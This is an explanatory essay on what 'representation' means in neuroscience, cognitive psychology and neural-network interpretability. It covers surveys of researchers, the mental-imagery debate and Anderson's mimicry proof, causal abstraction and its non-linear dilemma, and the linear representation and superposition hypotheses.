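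He answers that it lets them use the structure of one thing as a model of another. Suppose you find a computer on a beach and want to know how it works. You could describe every voltage in it, but it is easier to suppose that some voltages represent 1 and others 0, guess that the machine adds numbers, and look for circuits that carry out the steps of addition. Arithmetic then serves as a model of the electronics. It narrows the hypotheses worth considering, and you can use it to work out which part of the machine should correspond to which number. Researchers have done this with the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating astronomical relationships. They use the irregular motion of the moon as a model of one of its parts, a pin that moves in a slot.

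Neuroscientists treat brains in a similar way. A mouse that has wandered in search of food can often take an efficient route home. Geometry relates the distances and directions the mouse has travelled to the route back, so geometry is a rough model of what the mouse's brain does. Neuroscientists can then look for internal steps that match the steps of the geometric calculation. Richmond would rather say that "the environment models the brain" than, as people often do, that the brain models the environment.

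On this account, calling something a misrepresentation is mostly a way of simplifying the model. Whether something is a face depends on how it looks, and a brain that recognises faces usually follows this relationship. Scientists set the exceptions aside as errors, much as mineralogists call a crystal "imperfect" when it doesn't fit the standard description. If the exceptions reveal something about the mechanism, as faces seen in electrical outlets might, scientists can bring them back into the model. It isn't important whether someone fooled by a perfect fake face has *really* misrepresented it.

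Richmond considers himself a realist about representations, though his view can sound like saying that they are a convenient fiction. An ecologist might explain a change in fish populations by the loss of trees nearby. That explanation can be true even though biologists tend to agree that neither "fish" nor "tree" names a well-defined natural kind. Similarly, the brain activity that neuroscientists call representations is as real as the fish and trees, and so are its effects.

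Richmond also thinks his position protects deflationism from its most persistent critics. Frances Egan, deflationism's main defender, describes talk of representation as a "gloss" that links the mathematics of a theory to the abilities it explains. Her critics answer that if being a representation is a trivial status, she might as well join those who want to abolish the notion, and if it is a substantial one, somebody ought to define it. Richmond avoids the choice by making no claim about the status.

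One objection is that this view seems to let people call anything a representation of anything. One mouse's brain is an excellent model of another's, but nobody wants to say that it represents the other's. Richmond agrees, and says that his account would be hopeless as a definition. The practice is still constrained, because the model has to be accurate about causes and help explain the ability in question.

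This condition is stricter than it may seem. A model that describes the fruit network's last layer in terms of size predicts the network's answers and the effects of editing its input. Adding redness to the model doesn't improve it. So if the question is how the network tells large fruit from small, Richmond would have no more reason than Harding to say that it represents redness. The edits to Othello-GPT's board are also good evidence on both views. The two sides disagree about whether such experiments detect a special property, but they disagree much less about which experiments to run.

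### What researchers say when asked

Luis Favela had often heard philosophers say that everyone knows what neuroscientists mean by "representation", so he and Edouard Machery ran a survey to check. *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (Favela and Machery, 2023) reports 736 completed surveys, after recruitment through 14,338 emails and advertisements on blogs and mailing lists. After exclusions, the analysis covered 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. The overwhelming majority of each group said that cognition involves representations.

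Participants read four short accounts of experiments, with pictures. In one, researchers record from a single neuron in the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces, while a person looks at alternating faces and houses. Participants then rated six descriptions of the brain's response from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"). The descriptions were that it represents the stimulus, is about it, identifies it, carries information about it, responds to it and processes it. In three of the four studies, half the participants read a different version.

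| What participants read | What Favela and Machery found |
|---|---|
| The response came from a single neuron, or from a whole brain area | No significant difference |
| The area responded only to faces, or also to houses | Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" when it responded only to faces; the difference for neuroscientists was not significant |
| The response merely correlated with faces, or also had a role in a wider network | No significant effect on "represents" |
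| A face-responsive area responded once to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to say that it misrepresented the house |

Neuroscientists and psychologists accepted that the brain "responds to" and "processes" the stimulus. In the first study, their average answer to whether it "represents" the stimulus was "neither agree nor disagree". Most individual answers were also near the middle, so the average wasn't the result of strong agreement and strong disagreement cancelling out. Favela and Machery conclude that the concept is imprecise and may not even separate representations from natural signs such as smoke, which carries information about a fire but can't misrepresent one. They considered reforming or eliminating the concept, but have since taken more interest in the possibility that its vagueness is useful. In the podcast, Favela compares it to "gene", a loose term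 that helps different kinds of biologists talk to one another. Vilarroya (2017), in *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, had already observed that the lack of an accepted definition had not held back research.

These results count against the demanding view, because a role in a wider network made no detectable difference to whether people called the response a representation. But they support pluralism only in part. If each discipline had its own settled concept, the answers should differ between disciplines, and they barely do. If most neuroscientists worked at Level 1, they should have agreed that the neuron represents faces, just as they agreed that it carries information about them. The respondents seem to have no settled concept, or to have several and no way to tell which one to use in answering. A pluralist would point out that the accounts leave out what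 the researchers want to explain. The evidence on misrepresentation is the weakest, since a single response to a house could easily look like noise.

In a commentary with the same title as the survey, Richmond (2023) objects to the survey's conclusion. He argues that failing to sort cases clearly counts against a concept only if the concept is meant to sort them. Engineers model traffic with the mathematics of fluids. If a survey asked them whether they agree that "the traffic is a fluid", their answers would be no evidence of how useful the comparison is. Richmond would rather test what scientists can do after they describe a state as a representation, such as which predictions they make.

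### Measuring the parts separately

The vagueness of "representation" does less harm if researchers can say exactly what they have found. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) proposes four terms to help them do this. In its example, a person looks at an apple and decides whether to eat it. Let $s$ be the ripeness of the apple, $r$ the response of some neurons, and $n$ another feature, such as the colour of the packaging. As before, $H$ is uncertainty and $I$ is mutual information.

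- Sensitivity is $I(s;r)/H(s)$, the share of the uncertainty about ripeness that the response removes.
- Specificity is $I(s;r)/H(r)$, the share of the variation in the response that ripeness explains.
- Invariance is $1 - I(n;r \mid s)/H(r \mid s)$. It equals 1 if the packaging makes no difference to the response among equally ripe apples.
- Functionality means that later processes get their information about ripeness from this response. It is a causal matter, so the best evidence comes from interventions.

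Suppose half the apples are ripe, and half of each group, ripe and unripe, come in red packaging and the rest in green. The neurons produce a different pattern for each of the four combinations of ripeness and packaging. Ripeness has one bit of uncertainty, and knowing the pattern removes all of it, so sensitivity is 1. The pattern has two bits of uncertainty, and knowing ripeness removes one, so specificity is 0.5. Among ripe apples, the packaging completely determines the pattern, so invariance is 0. If random noise, rather than packaging, determined which of the two patterns occurred within each group, sensitivity and specificity would stay the same, but invariance would rise to 1.

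The results depend on which other features the researchers consider. If red apples in the experiment tend to be ripe and green ones don't, neurons that respond to colour will seem to respond to ripeness. The solution is to include apples that are green when ripe, and to measure sensitivity to ripeness while holding colour fixed. The negated sentences that revealed the problem with the truth probes in LLaMA served the same purpose.

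These terms let researchers tell whether two studies that both report a "representation" found the same thing. A decoder estimates sensitivity, while a model that works in the other direction, predicting the neurons' response from the stimulus, estimates specificity. Pohl and colleagues discuss research on neurons in the parietal cortex that respond to how many items an animal sees. These neurons are sensitive to number, and when researchers inactivated them with drugs, monkeys stopped responding to number. Researchers still disagree about invariance, because some studies found that the response also depends on the size of the items. The neurons may represent number or a mixture of number and size, and it is clear what kind of experiment would help answer that question.

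Comparing scores requires more care. Neurons that score higher for ripeness than for colour may only have had a poor colour decoder.

Pohl and colleagues suggest that the framework would apply naturally to artificial networks, but any reversible code could scramble the activation patterns without changing their sensitivity, specificity or invariance. Trained networks also usually compute their activations without random noise. If no two inputs produce the same activation, the activation determines the input, and its sensitivity is 1 for every property that the input determines. The raw pixels of a photograph would score just as well. To make the measure informative, researchers have to restrict the decoder, usually to a linear one, which brings back Level 2's assumption about which formats the network can use.

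### From "decodable" to "used"

Pluralism makes it easy to establish a claim in one sense of a word and then rely on it in another. For example, a researcher might show that a probe can decode a property and write that the model "represents" it. A reader might take this to mean that the model uses the property, and expect the model to behave differently without it. The researcher's claim is true at Level 2, but the reader has inferred a Level 3 claim that nobody has tested.

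The philosopher Rosa Cao makes a similar point about brains in the discussion Middlebrooks hosted. She is happy for neuroscientists to keep using the word "representation" for states that have little to do with mental representation, and says that "the only bad part is equivocating between the two". The neuroscientist John Krakauer thinks the shared word has already misled his field into hoping that correlations in neurons would explain thought.

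Pluralists reply that researchers can prevent the slide by naming the level. Cao, Krakauer and fourteen others wrote *What are we talking about?* for The Transmitter. The sixteen hold different and often opposing views of representation, but they agreed that a catalogue of the word's senses would help.

Take an invented claim: "Layer 20 of this customer-service model represents whether the customer is angry." The figures here are invented too.

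| Level | The claim, rewritten | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Activations at layer 20 carry information about whether the customer is angry. | Some decoder, however complex, does better than chance on new messages. |
| 2 | A linear probe can read the customer's anger from layer 20, so later layers could use it. | The probe is right about 95% of new messages. |
| 3 | The model uses what layer 20 encodes about anger to decide whether to apologise. | Pushing activations from "angry" towards "calm" cuts apologies from 80% of replies to 20%; random changes of the same size have little effect. |

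Suppose the researchers have only the result from the linear probe, and the company wants the model to apologise less. The original sentence suggests that editing layer 20 would work. The Level 2 version means only that later layers could use the information, and the model might apologise whenever a message contains the word "refund". Even the Level 3 version needs further checks, because layer 20 might encode the capital letters and exclamation marks that angry customers tend to use. The researchers should therefore try calm messages in capitals too. Harding's test for misrepresentation would be a separate step.

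Naming the level works only as long as people keep the label. Machery used to favour reforming scientific concepts but has become sceptical, because other people soon ignore or change the new definitions. A press release would probably drop the words "at Level 2". It is safer to leave out "represents" and write that a probe can decode the customer's anger, or that the model uses that information.

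Richmond's account suggests that the word "representation" is still useful earlier in the research, when scientists are deciding what to look for, which would be a reason not to eliminate it. Without the idea that Othello-GPT might represent a board, nobody would have had much reason to train probes for its sixty-four squares.

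## The view that format cannot be settled apart from process

The claim that a network's later layers could use some information is partly a claim about the format of that information. Psychologists argued for much of the 1970s about the format of mental images, such as the picture people seem to see when they count the windows of their house from memory. Some held that a mental image has a spatial layout, as a picture does. Others held that it consists of propositions, the same kind that store what people learn from reading. Both sides agreed that people experience seeing an image. They disagreed about what underlies the experience, and many of them hoped that reaction times would settle the matter.

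### Turning and scanning an image

In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of three-dimensional shapes built from cubes. In some pairs, both drawings showed the same shape from different angles. In others, one shape was a mirror image of the other, so no rotation could make them match. People had to say whether the two shapes were the same, and the time they took to answer increased almost linearly with the angle between the shapes. They seemed to be rotating an image of one shape until it lined up with the other. Someone who turned an image at a steady 60 degrees a second, for example, would need one second for 60 degrees and three seconds for 180, plus the time to look at the drawings and respond.

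Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) compare a mental image to the display on a computer screen. The computer generates the display from data stored in another form. In the mind, other processes then inspect the image. On the rival view, images are like lights that flash on the outside of a computer while it adds. The lights vary with the calculation but do not affect it.

On the screen account, images *depict* things. Each part of a depiction represents a part of the object, so the rear part of a mental image of a car represents the rear of the car, whereas the word "my" in the phrase "my car" does not represent any part of the car. A depiction also can't show a shape without giving it a size and an orientation, while a description can leave both out. If images depict, moving attention between two points on an image should take longer when the points are further apart.

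In Stephen Kosslyn's first test of this prediction, in 1973, people took longer to find parts of an imagined object that were further from where they had been focusing, but their attention also had to pass over more parts on the way. A network of propositions would give the same result if each link between neighbouring parts took a fixed time to cross. Kosslyn, Ball and Reiser later separated the two explanations by having people scan three different distances with zero, one or two letters in between. Scanning time increased with distance and, independently, with the number of letters.

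In their map experiment, people learned to draw an invented island that contained seven objects, including a hut, a tree and a rock. The 21 distances between pairs of objects all differed by at least half a centimetre. People then imagined the map, focused on one object and heard a word. Half of the time the word named an object on the map, and they had to scan to it and press a button on arrival. Otherwise they pressed a different button. People took longer to reach the named object when it was farther from the one they had focused on.

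A control group also imagined the map and focused on an object, but they only had to decide whether the word named something on the map, and they didn't have to consult the image. Distance had no effect on their response times. Kosslyn and colleagues take this as evidence that the image itself produced the distance effect in the main experiment. If an abstract list of objects had produced it, it should have appeared in the control group too.

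They make a similar argument about size. People take longer to find a part of an animal when they imagine the animal as small. On a propositional theory, this might be because a small image activates fewer facts about the animal, starting with those most closely associated with it. Claws are more closely associated with cats than heads are, but a cat's head is larger. People inspecting an image found the head faster, while people not told to use an image were faster to confirm that cats have claws. This counts against the simplest propositional theory, in which facts are activated in the same order whether or not people form an image.

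### Simulating what one knows would happen

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Seeing and Visualizing*, asks readers to imagine dropping a ball from ten feet and then from five. The longer fall takes longer to imagine because people know that longer falls take more time. This doesn't show that mental images obey the law of gravity.

People also imagine a fall wrongly when their beliefs about falling are wrong. In unpublished experiments by Ian Howard, metal rings fell behind a screen, and people tried to catch them by poking a rod through a hole. Their timing showed that they expected the rings to fall at a constant speed, and heavier rings to fall faster. Real rings accelerate, and their weight makes no difference to how fast they fall. Pylyshyn expects the times of imagined falls to show the same mistakes.

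The same explanation applies to the map. People know that it takes longer to look across a greater distance, and the instructions asked them to scan to an object and press a button when they got there. They may have acted out the journey as instructed, including a suitable delay. The control group doesn't rule this out, because nobody asked its members to imagine a journey. Even the result about the cat can be explained this way, since people know that a head is easier to see than claws.

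According to Pylyshyn, what happens in an image depends on what the person intends to imagine, what they know about how things look and behave, and constraints from how the mind is built. Only the constraints would reveal the format of images. One way to look for them is to change what people believe and see whether this changes how long they take. Pylyshyn has since argued that the effect of distance disappears when people don't think it would occur in the situation they are imagining. Kosslyn has replied that people needn't scan an image every time they inspect it, so the effect may be absent only because they didn't scan. To decide between them, an experimenter would need people who are certainly scanning but don't expect longer distances to take longer, and it is hard to see how to find them.

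### Anderson's mimicry argument

The psychologist John Anderson (1978) concludes that no experiment on behaviour could decide whether mental images are pictures or propositions, because such an experiment always tests a representation together with the processes that operate on it.

Either a pictorial or a propositional format can account for the rotation times if the process is assumed to turn the image gradually. Kosslyn and James Pomerantz had objected that a propositional system should find a turn of 180 degrees especially easy, because it could just swap terms such as "left" and "right". But a pictorial format doesn't require gradual turning either. A computer that stores an image as a grid of points can turn it by 180 degrees in a single step, with no more calculation than for 10 degrees. A propositional theorist can also assume gradual rotation, for example by having the system change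 a stated angle a little at a time.

Anderson then proves the point in general. He divides any model of the mind into an encoding process $E$, which turns a stimulus $S$ into an internal state, a transformation $T$, which turns one internal state into another, and a decoding process $D$, which turns an internal state into a response. Suppose that a second theory uses different internal states, and that a rule $f$ pairs each state of the first theory with exactly one state of the second. The rule in reverse is $f^{-1}$. The second theory can now use these processes, where each formula applies its rightmost part first:

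$$E^* = fE \qquad T^* = fTf^{-1} \qquad D^* = Df^{-1}$$

The second model encodes the stimulus as the first one would and translates the result with $f$. To transform a state, it translates the state back, applies $T$ and translates the outcome. To respond, it translates back once more and applies $D$. Each $f^{-1}$ undoes the $f$ before it, so the whole chain is

$$D^*T^*E^*(S) = Df^{-1}fTf^{-1}fE(S) = DTE(S),$$

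which is the first model's response to the same stimulus.

For example, one machine might store numbers as tally strokes and another as digits. The tally machine adds 5 to 7 by copying five strokes, one at a time, next to the seven. Here $f$ counts a row of strokes and writes the total in digits. The digit machine can mimic the tally machine by turning "7" and "5" back into strokes, pooling them and writing the count, 12. Anyone who sees only the problems and the answers can't tell the machines apart.

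It might seem that a stopwatch would help. Suppose that the tally machine copies one stroke a second, and that a digit machine using the method children learn at school needs one second for each digit of the answer. Their times are very different. But a digit machine could also count up from the first number by ones, at one number a second:

| Sum | Tallies | Digits, by the school method | Digits, counting up |
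|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 5 | 5 seconds | 2 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 7 + 50 | 50 seconds | 2 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 7 + 500 | 500 seconds | 3 seconds | 500 seconds |

Timing a calculation can rule out the use of digits with the school method, but the digits could still be used with a different method. Anderson makes the same claim about minds. He compares two models, the second of which passes through a matching state for every state of the first. The second model can therefore reproduce the first's timing as well as its answers, as long as it can complete each step quickly enough.

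A model that mimics another doesn't have to translate back and forth at every step. Anderson's example is an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Shepard, in which people saw a tilted letter and had to decide whether it was normal or a mirror image. His picture model stores the letter R as a grid of filled and empty squares and turns the grid in small steps. His propositional model stores a list of statements about the lengths of the letter's lines, the angles between them and the direction of each important point from an axis. If the propositional model followed the formula exactly, it would redraw the grid, turn it and describe it again at each step. But only the directions in the description would change, so the model can just adjust those by a few degrees each time.

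### Objections about cost and translation

The proof doesn't cover every pair of theories, because $f$ has to preserve all the distinctions in the first theory. A machine that records only whether a number is odd or even can't mimic the tally machine, since 5 and 7 would put it in the same state. In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Frederick Hayes-Roth (1978) lists five fallacies in the argument, including the assumption that an invertible function links the states of rival theories. He holds that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively, and that the analog models of imagery seem to differ from others in this way.

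A mercury column shows why analog models might be a problem. It can in principle stand at infinitely many heights, while a three-digit numeral has at most a thousand values, so no rule can pair heights with values one to one. Anderson's partial answer is that no system can respond to differences below a certain size. Only a limited number of heights can then affect behaviour, and a numeral with enough digits has a distinct value for each.

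The two formats would still tend to go wrong in different ways. A small disturbance to the column changes the reading slightly, but a single wrong digit can turn 20.0 into 90.0. A digit model could mimic the column's small errors by adding or subtracting a little at random, so the theorem still holds. But the digit model includes that rule only because someone has already observed the errors, while the column produces them without an extra rule. This is a reason to prefer the column as an explanation.

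Pylyshyn had also written that a representation needs to be assessed together with its processes, but he disagreed with Anderson's conclusion. According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, he regards "relative complexity evidence" as the main kind of evidence for choosing between programs that give the same answers. This evidence shows how much more time or effort some problems require than others, such as the difference between adding 5 and adding 500.

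As the table shows, such evidence can distinguish two methods, but it can't distinguish strokes from digits unless we also know which steps each machine can take and how long each step takes. If we knew that the digit machine could add whole columns at once, we would have good reason to doubt that it spends 500 seconds counting. Similarly, psychologists could learn much more from reaction times about the format of images if they already knew the mind's basic operations.

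Anderson replied to both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979), but his original paper had already discussed timing and computational demands at some length. There he admits that a mimic may have to work faster than the model it copies to fit the translations in. In the counting machine, going from 99 to 100 changes three digits while going from 100 to 101 changes only one, so the machine must be fast enough for the hardest step and wait after the easy ones. Anderson says we don't know enough about the brain to rule out such adjustments, so part of his argument depends on what physiologists knew in 1978.

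Anderson also accepts that psychologists can use standards other than fit to behaviour, such as efficiency. The programming language LISP originally stored everything as lists, and its successor INTERLISP added grids and strings because lists were very slow for some kinds of information. By analogy, he finds it plausible that people have separate codes for spatial, verbal and abstract information. Simplicity, another standard, favours a single code for everything. He thinks research using these standards might show how many codes there are, but not whether any of them is a picture.

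David Rumelhart and Donald Norman later judged that the imagery controversy was not a fundamental disagreement. That seems right about pictures and propositions as the two sides usually described them, because each side could add whatever process the data required. Format still matters, because once the available operations are fixed, it determines whether adding 500 takes three steps or 500. A claim that a system uses a certain format is therefore a claim about which operations its actual processes can perform in few steps.

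Anderson thought psychology could still make progress despite his result. A model that specifies both its representations and its processes makes predictions that can fail, and a failed prediction counts equally against that model and every model that mimics it. He thought no model at the time could account for all the existing results on imagery, so psychologists had plenty to do before they needed to choose between equally good models.

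### Looking inside the system

Anderson thought one kind of evidence could settle the matter. If scientists opened the brain and saw a grid of points on its surface in the shape of the imagined object, it would be unreasonable to keep doubting that the brain used such a grid. He considered this discovery possible in principle but unlikely.

Researchers who study artificial networks can record every activation and read the weights that turn it into the next one. This removes much of the freedom that Anderson's argument relied on. The weights determine what the later layers do, so a theorist can't assume an extra process to make up for a difference in format.

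Nobody can see digits or pictures in an activation, so a researcher who claims that a network carries out a particular algorithm needs a translation between activations and the algorithm's steps. *Causal abstraction* is a standard for judging such claims. It treats the algorithm as a set of variables linked by rules, and it requires that changing one of these variables have the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

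For example, the proposed algorithm for the fruit network might be to estimate the fruit's size and then answer "large" or "small". The translation describes each activation by its distances along the redness and size arrows, which are 1.2 and 1.6 for the green apple and 2.6 and −0.7 for the cherry. Replacing the green apple's size value with the cherry's gives 1.2 and −0.7, which translates back into the activation (0.16, 1.38). If the network follows this algorithm, its answer should change to "small", and it does. Replacing the redness value instead leaves the answer at "large", as expected.

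Such an exchange is an *interchange intervention*. Unlike in ordinary activation patching, the researcher replaces only the part of the activation that is supposed to hold one variable. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of exchanges after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

In a larger network, nobody knows in advance which part of the activation to exchange. A method called distributed alignment search finds it by training a translation of the activation, so that the network's answers after each exchange match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. The method then tests the translation on new examples. The translation has to be reversible, because the network can only continue its calculation from an activation. Each intervention translates the activation, changes part of the result and translates it back, the same pattern as Anderson's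 $fTf^{-1}$.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

Most researchers who use this method allow only linear translations, which in the fruit network means choosing a new pair of arrows. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require translations to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter, Julian Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without this restriction, and under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task.

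A deliberately absurd algorithm for the fruit network shows how this can happen. It checks whether the fruit is red, and whether it is either a red apple or a lime. If both checks give the same result, the algorithm outputs "large". Otherwise it outputs "small".

| Photograph | Activation | Is it red? | Is it a red apple or a lime? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red apple | (3, 1) | yes | yes | large |
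| Cherry | (1, 2.5) | yes | no | small |
| Green apple | (2, 0) | no | no | large |
| Lime | (0, 1.2) | no | yes | small |

The algorithm is right about all four fruits, but the network doesn't work like this, since its answers don't depend on redness. Now suppose the translation is just a copy of the table. It converts an activation into the two replies in the same row, and any two replies back into the activation in their row.

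In a test, a researcher might replace the green apple's "no" to the question about redness with the red apple's "yes". The replies are now "yes" and "no", so the algorithm predicts "small". The translation converts these replies into the cherry's activation, and the network outputs "small". Every other exchange works too, because every combination of replies has a row in the table and the network's output for that row is correct. The interchange intervention accuracy is therefore 100%, entirely because of the table.

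The theorem extends this trick to real networks and needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all strings of text can.
- Every input produces a different activation at every layer, so that an activation identifies its input in the way that it identifies a photograph in the table.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it, so that the translation can always find one that gives the predicted answer.
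- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring numerical rounding, the assumption that different inputs produce different activations almost certainly holds for a transformer before training. The assumption about outputs can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all of their possible outputs. The theorem covers exchanges of values that actual inputs or earlier exchanges can produce, and researchers normally make exchanges of this kind.

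The proof shows only that a suitable translation exists. That translation might be so complicated that no one could ever find it, so the researchers also tried to train translations of different kinds. In one task, a small network received four items and had to output "yes" if the first two and the last two were both equal pairs or both unequal pairs, and "no" otherwise. For A, A, B, C, the correct answer is "no" because only the first pair is equal. The trained network was right more than 99% of the time.

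The first algorithm tested works out the two equalities separately and then compares them. With a linear translation, exchanges were much less accurate in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which could suggest that the network works out the equalities early and has merged them by the third layer. With a nonlinear translation, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so the evidence for this conclusion disappeared. The most complex translation achieved over 80% accuracy even in an untrained network with random weights.

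In practice, however, the claim did not hold for "any algorithm". For an algorithm that begins by copying the first item, accuracy stayed at around 50% with every kind of translation. Further experiments suggest that the nonlinear translation was not powerful enough in this case.

The results for language models are more striking. Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million weights had to continue text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right name is Juana. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was introduced first or second. The algorithm then picks the other person's name.

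Although only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned this task, a nonlinear translation could match the algorithm to all the models, and the match was perfect for models with random weights. In the largest model, the ability began to appear at about training step 3,000, but a translation with eight layers matched the algorithm to the model almost perfectly from the start of training.

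These results go beyond the theorem, which applies only to networks that can do the task. They also make it hard to treat the accuracy of exchanges as evidence about the network. A network with random weights has no method for working out who received the mango, but its activations contain that information because different sentences produce different activations. The translation learns to use the information during its own training, so the researchers find the algorithm they were looking for.

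### Restrictions that make the test informative

Restricting the translation to linear maps rules out the absurd algorithm for the fruit network. The network's last step is a sum, so under a linear translation each of the two new values makes its own contribution to the total, and the answer is "large" if the total is above zero. One of these values answers "Is it a red apple or a lime?", which is "yes" for the red apple and "no" for the cherry. When the fruit is red, the red apple's value must give a higher total than the cherry's, because "yes" should lead to "large" and "no" to "small". When the fruit is green, the red apple's value must give a lower total than the cherry's, because "yes" should now lead to "small" and "no" to "large". Exchanging one value for the other changes the total by the same amount whether the fruit is red or green, so no linear translation can meet both requirements.

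The linear translations for Pythia were also more believable. In the largest model, their accuracy roughly followed the model's own progress on the task and became nearly perfect only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive to conclude that the model encodes the variable linearly, but say that they cannot justify this formally. The linear translations were sometimes more accurate than the model itself, which suggests that they too may have learned part of the task.

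Another restriction is to test the translation on inputs unlike those it was trained on. The nonlinear translation failed when the researchers used one set of names for training and a completely different set for testing. A look-up table would fail in the same way, since it has no row for a new name. The new examples have to differ in a way that memorised cases can't cover, because the translations for untrained networks passed an ordinary test on fresh examples. The edits to Othello-GPT that produced impossible boards come close to meeting this standard.

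Researchers can also run the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the network, as Li and colleagues did with their probes. If the copy does equally well, the result can't be evidence of anything the network learned. The Pythia results fail this check with the powerful nonlinear translations, a problem that testing only the trained model would not have revealed.

Deciding how much complexity to allow is harder. As Pythia trained, simpler translations became sufficient, and eventually one or two layers were enough for a perfect match. Something in the model must have changed to make the variable easier to extract, so a graph of accuracy against complexity is more informative than a single score. But there is no agreed way to weigh accuracy against complexity. Researchers who use probes had the same debate and proposed several solutions, such as measuring how well a probe can memorise arbitrary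 labels, without settling on one.

Full access to a network therefore solves only part of Anderson's problem. Researchers no longer have to guess at the processes, but they still have to choose a translation, and that choice includes an assumption about format. If they allow only linear translations and the network encodes the relevant property nonlinearly, an algorithm that the network uses may fail the test. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and using linear translations when there is reason to believe that the relevant properties are linearly encoded. The evidence for linear encoding has to come from outside the test.

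## The view that networks encode properties as directions

Tests that allow only linear translations are trustworthy where networks encode properties linearly, so it matters how often they do. Interpretability researchers call their theory about this the linear representation hypothesis. It is a theory of format, covering both how a network encodes each property and how many properties share one activation. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase to cognitive science, where Pitz and colleagues used it in 1976 for the idea that people encode numbers along an imaginary line. Elhage and colleagues popularised its current meaning in 2022. Five papers had used the phrase by the end of that year, and another 447 used it in 2025.

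### An activation as a weighted sum

Barez and colleagues write the hypothesis as

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation for the input $x$, $\phi_i$ is the direction for one property, and $\alpha_i$ is the strength of that property in this input. In the fruit network, the red apple's distances along the redness and size arrows are 2.6 and 1.8. Multiplying each arrow by its distance and adding the results gives back the apple's activation:

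$$2.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) + 1.8 \times (0.8, -0.6) = (3, 1)$$

The hypothesis is that when a network's activation is written as a weighted sum of directions, each weight tracks a property of the input. The same direction should work for every input, and adding more of it should change the network's behaviour as if the input had more of the property. Being able to write an activation as such a sum is not evidence for the hypothesis, since any two directions on graph paper that aren't parallel can be combined to reach any point on it.

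Some early evidence came from networks that give each word a vector. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "queen" from the one for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if both pairs differed along the same gender direction. The pattern was less general than this example suggests. A set of word vectors called GloVe completed 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

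In 2024, the interpretability researcher Lewis Smith pointed out that people were using one name for two hypotheses. In the *weak* form, networks represent some properties as directions. In the *strong* form, they do this for every property they use. Examples are enough to establish the weak form, and Lee and colleagues list many, including the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, and political perspective. If the strong form is true, a full list of directions and their strengths would describe everything that an activation represents.

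### Why the format is cheap to use

If a unit in the next layer has the weights (0.8, −0.6), its weighted sum is the distance along the size arrow. The unit therefore computes the fruit's size in one step, and redness does not affect the result because the two arrows are at right angles. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) quotes a passage in which Elhage and colleagues give this as a reason to expect linear encoding. If a network encoded size nonlinearly, the next layer could not pick it out in a single step.

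Othello-GPT illustrates the difference in computation. A layer can read in one step whether the disc on a square belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and the network needs this information to find legal moves. A layer that needed the disc's colour would have to do more computation, because the network does not encode colour linearly.

Anderson thought that psychologists knew too little about the mind's basic operations to infer a representation's format from the processing it would require. That objection has less force here, because a weighted sum is a basic operation of every layer. But the argument shows only that linear encoding would be convenient, since a network could use several layers to extract a property. Lee and colleagues describe the idea that networks tend to encode properties in ways that make them easy to retrieve as largely speculative.

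### Superposition

A layer of 1,000 units has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, and language models seem to need to encode far more properties than that. The *superposition hypothesis* is that networks encode more properties than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles, which causes some errors.

Suppose that a layer of two units has to record whether a fruit has a bruise, a sticker or a stalk. The three arrows are furthest apart at 120 degrees, for example (1, 0) for the bruise, (−0.5, 0.87) for the sticker and (−0.5, −0.87) for the stalk. The network adds together the arrows for whichever properties are present. A later unit reads each property by measuring the distance along its arrow. Garg and colleagues give the general formula for a reading:

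$$\hat{z}_i = \sum_j z_j \langle b_i, a_j \rangle$$

$z_j$ is the true strength of property $j$, $a_j$ is the arrow that writes it, and $b_i$ is the arrow that reads property $i$. The angle brackets mean multiplying the matching numbers of two arrows and adding the products. In this example, the same arrow writes and reads each property. The sum is 1 for an arrow with itself and −0.5 for any two different arrows, so the reading for the bruise is its true strength minus two *interference* terms, half the strength of the sticker and half the strength of the stalk.

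| What the fruit has | Activation | Bruise reading | Sticker reading | Stalk reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruise | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Bruise and sticker | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Bruise, sticker and stalk | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one property is present, replacing negative readings with zero removes the interference completely. When two are present, their readings are half what they should be, but a cut-off of 0.25 still identifies them correctly. When all three are present, the arrows cancel out, so the readings are the same as for a fruit with none of the properties. The cut-off therefore fails for only one of the eight possible combinations, which occurs in one photograph in a million if each property independently occurs in 1% of photographs. Superposition works well when properties are *sparse*, meaning that few of them are present at once.

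It also works better in larger layers. Any two of the three arrows overlap by 0.5, ignoring the sign. But for ten billion random directions in a space of 10,000 dimensions, a standard bound that Garg and colleagues use gives at least a 98% chance that every pair overlaps by less than 0.1.

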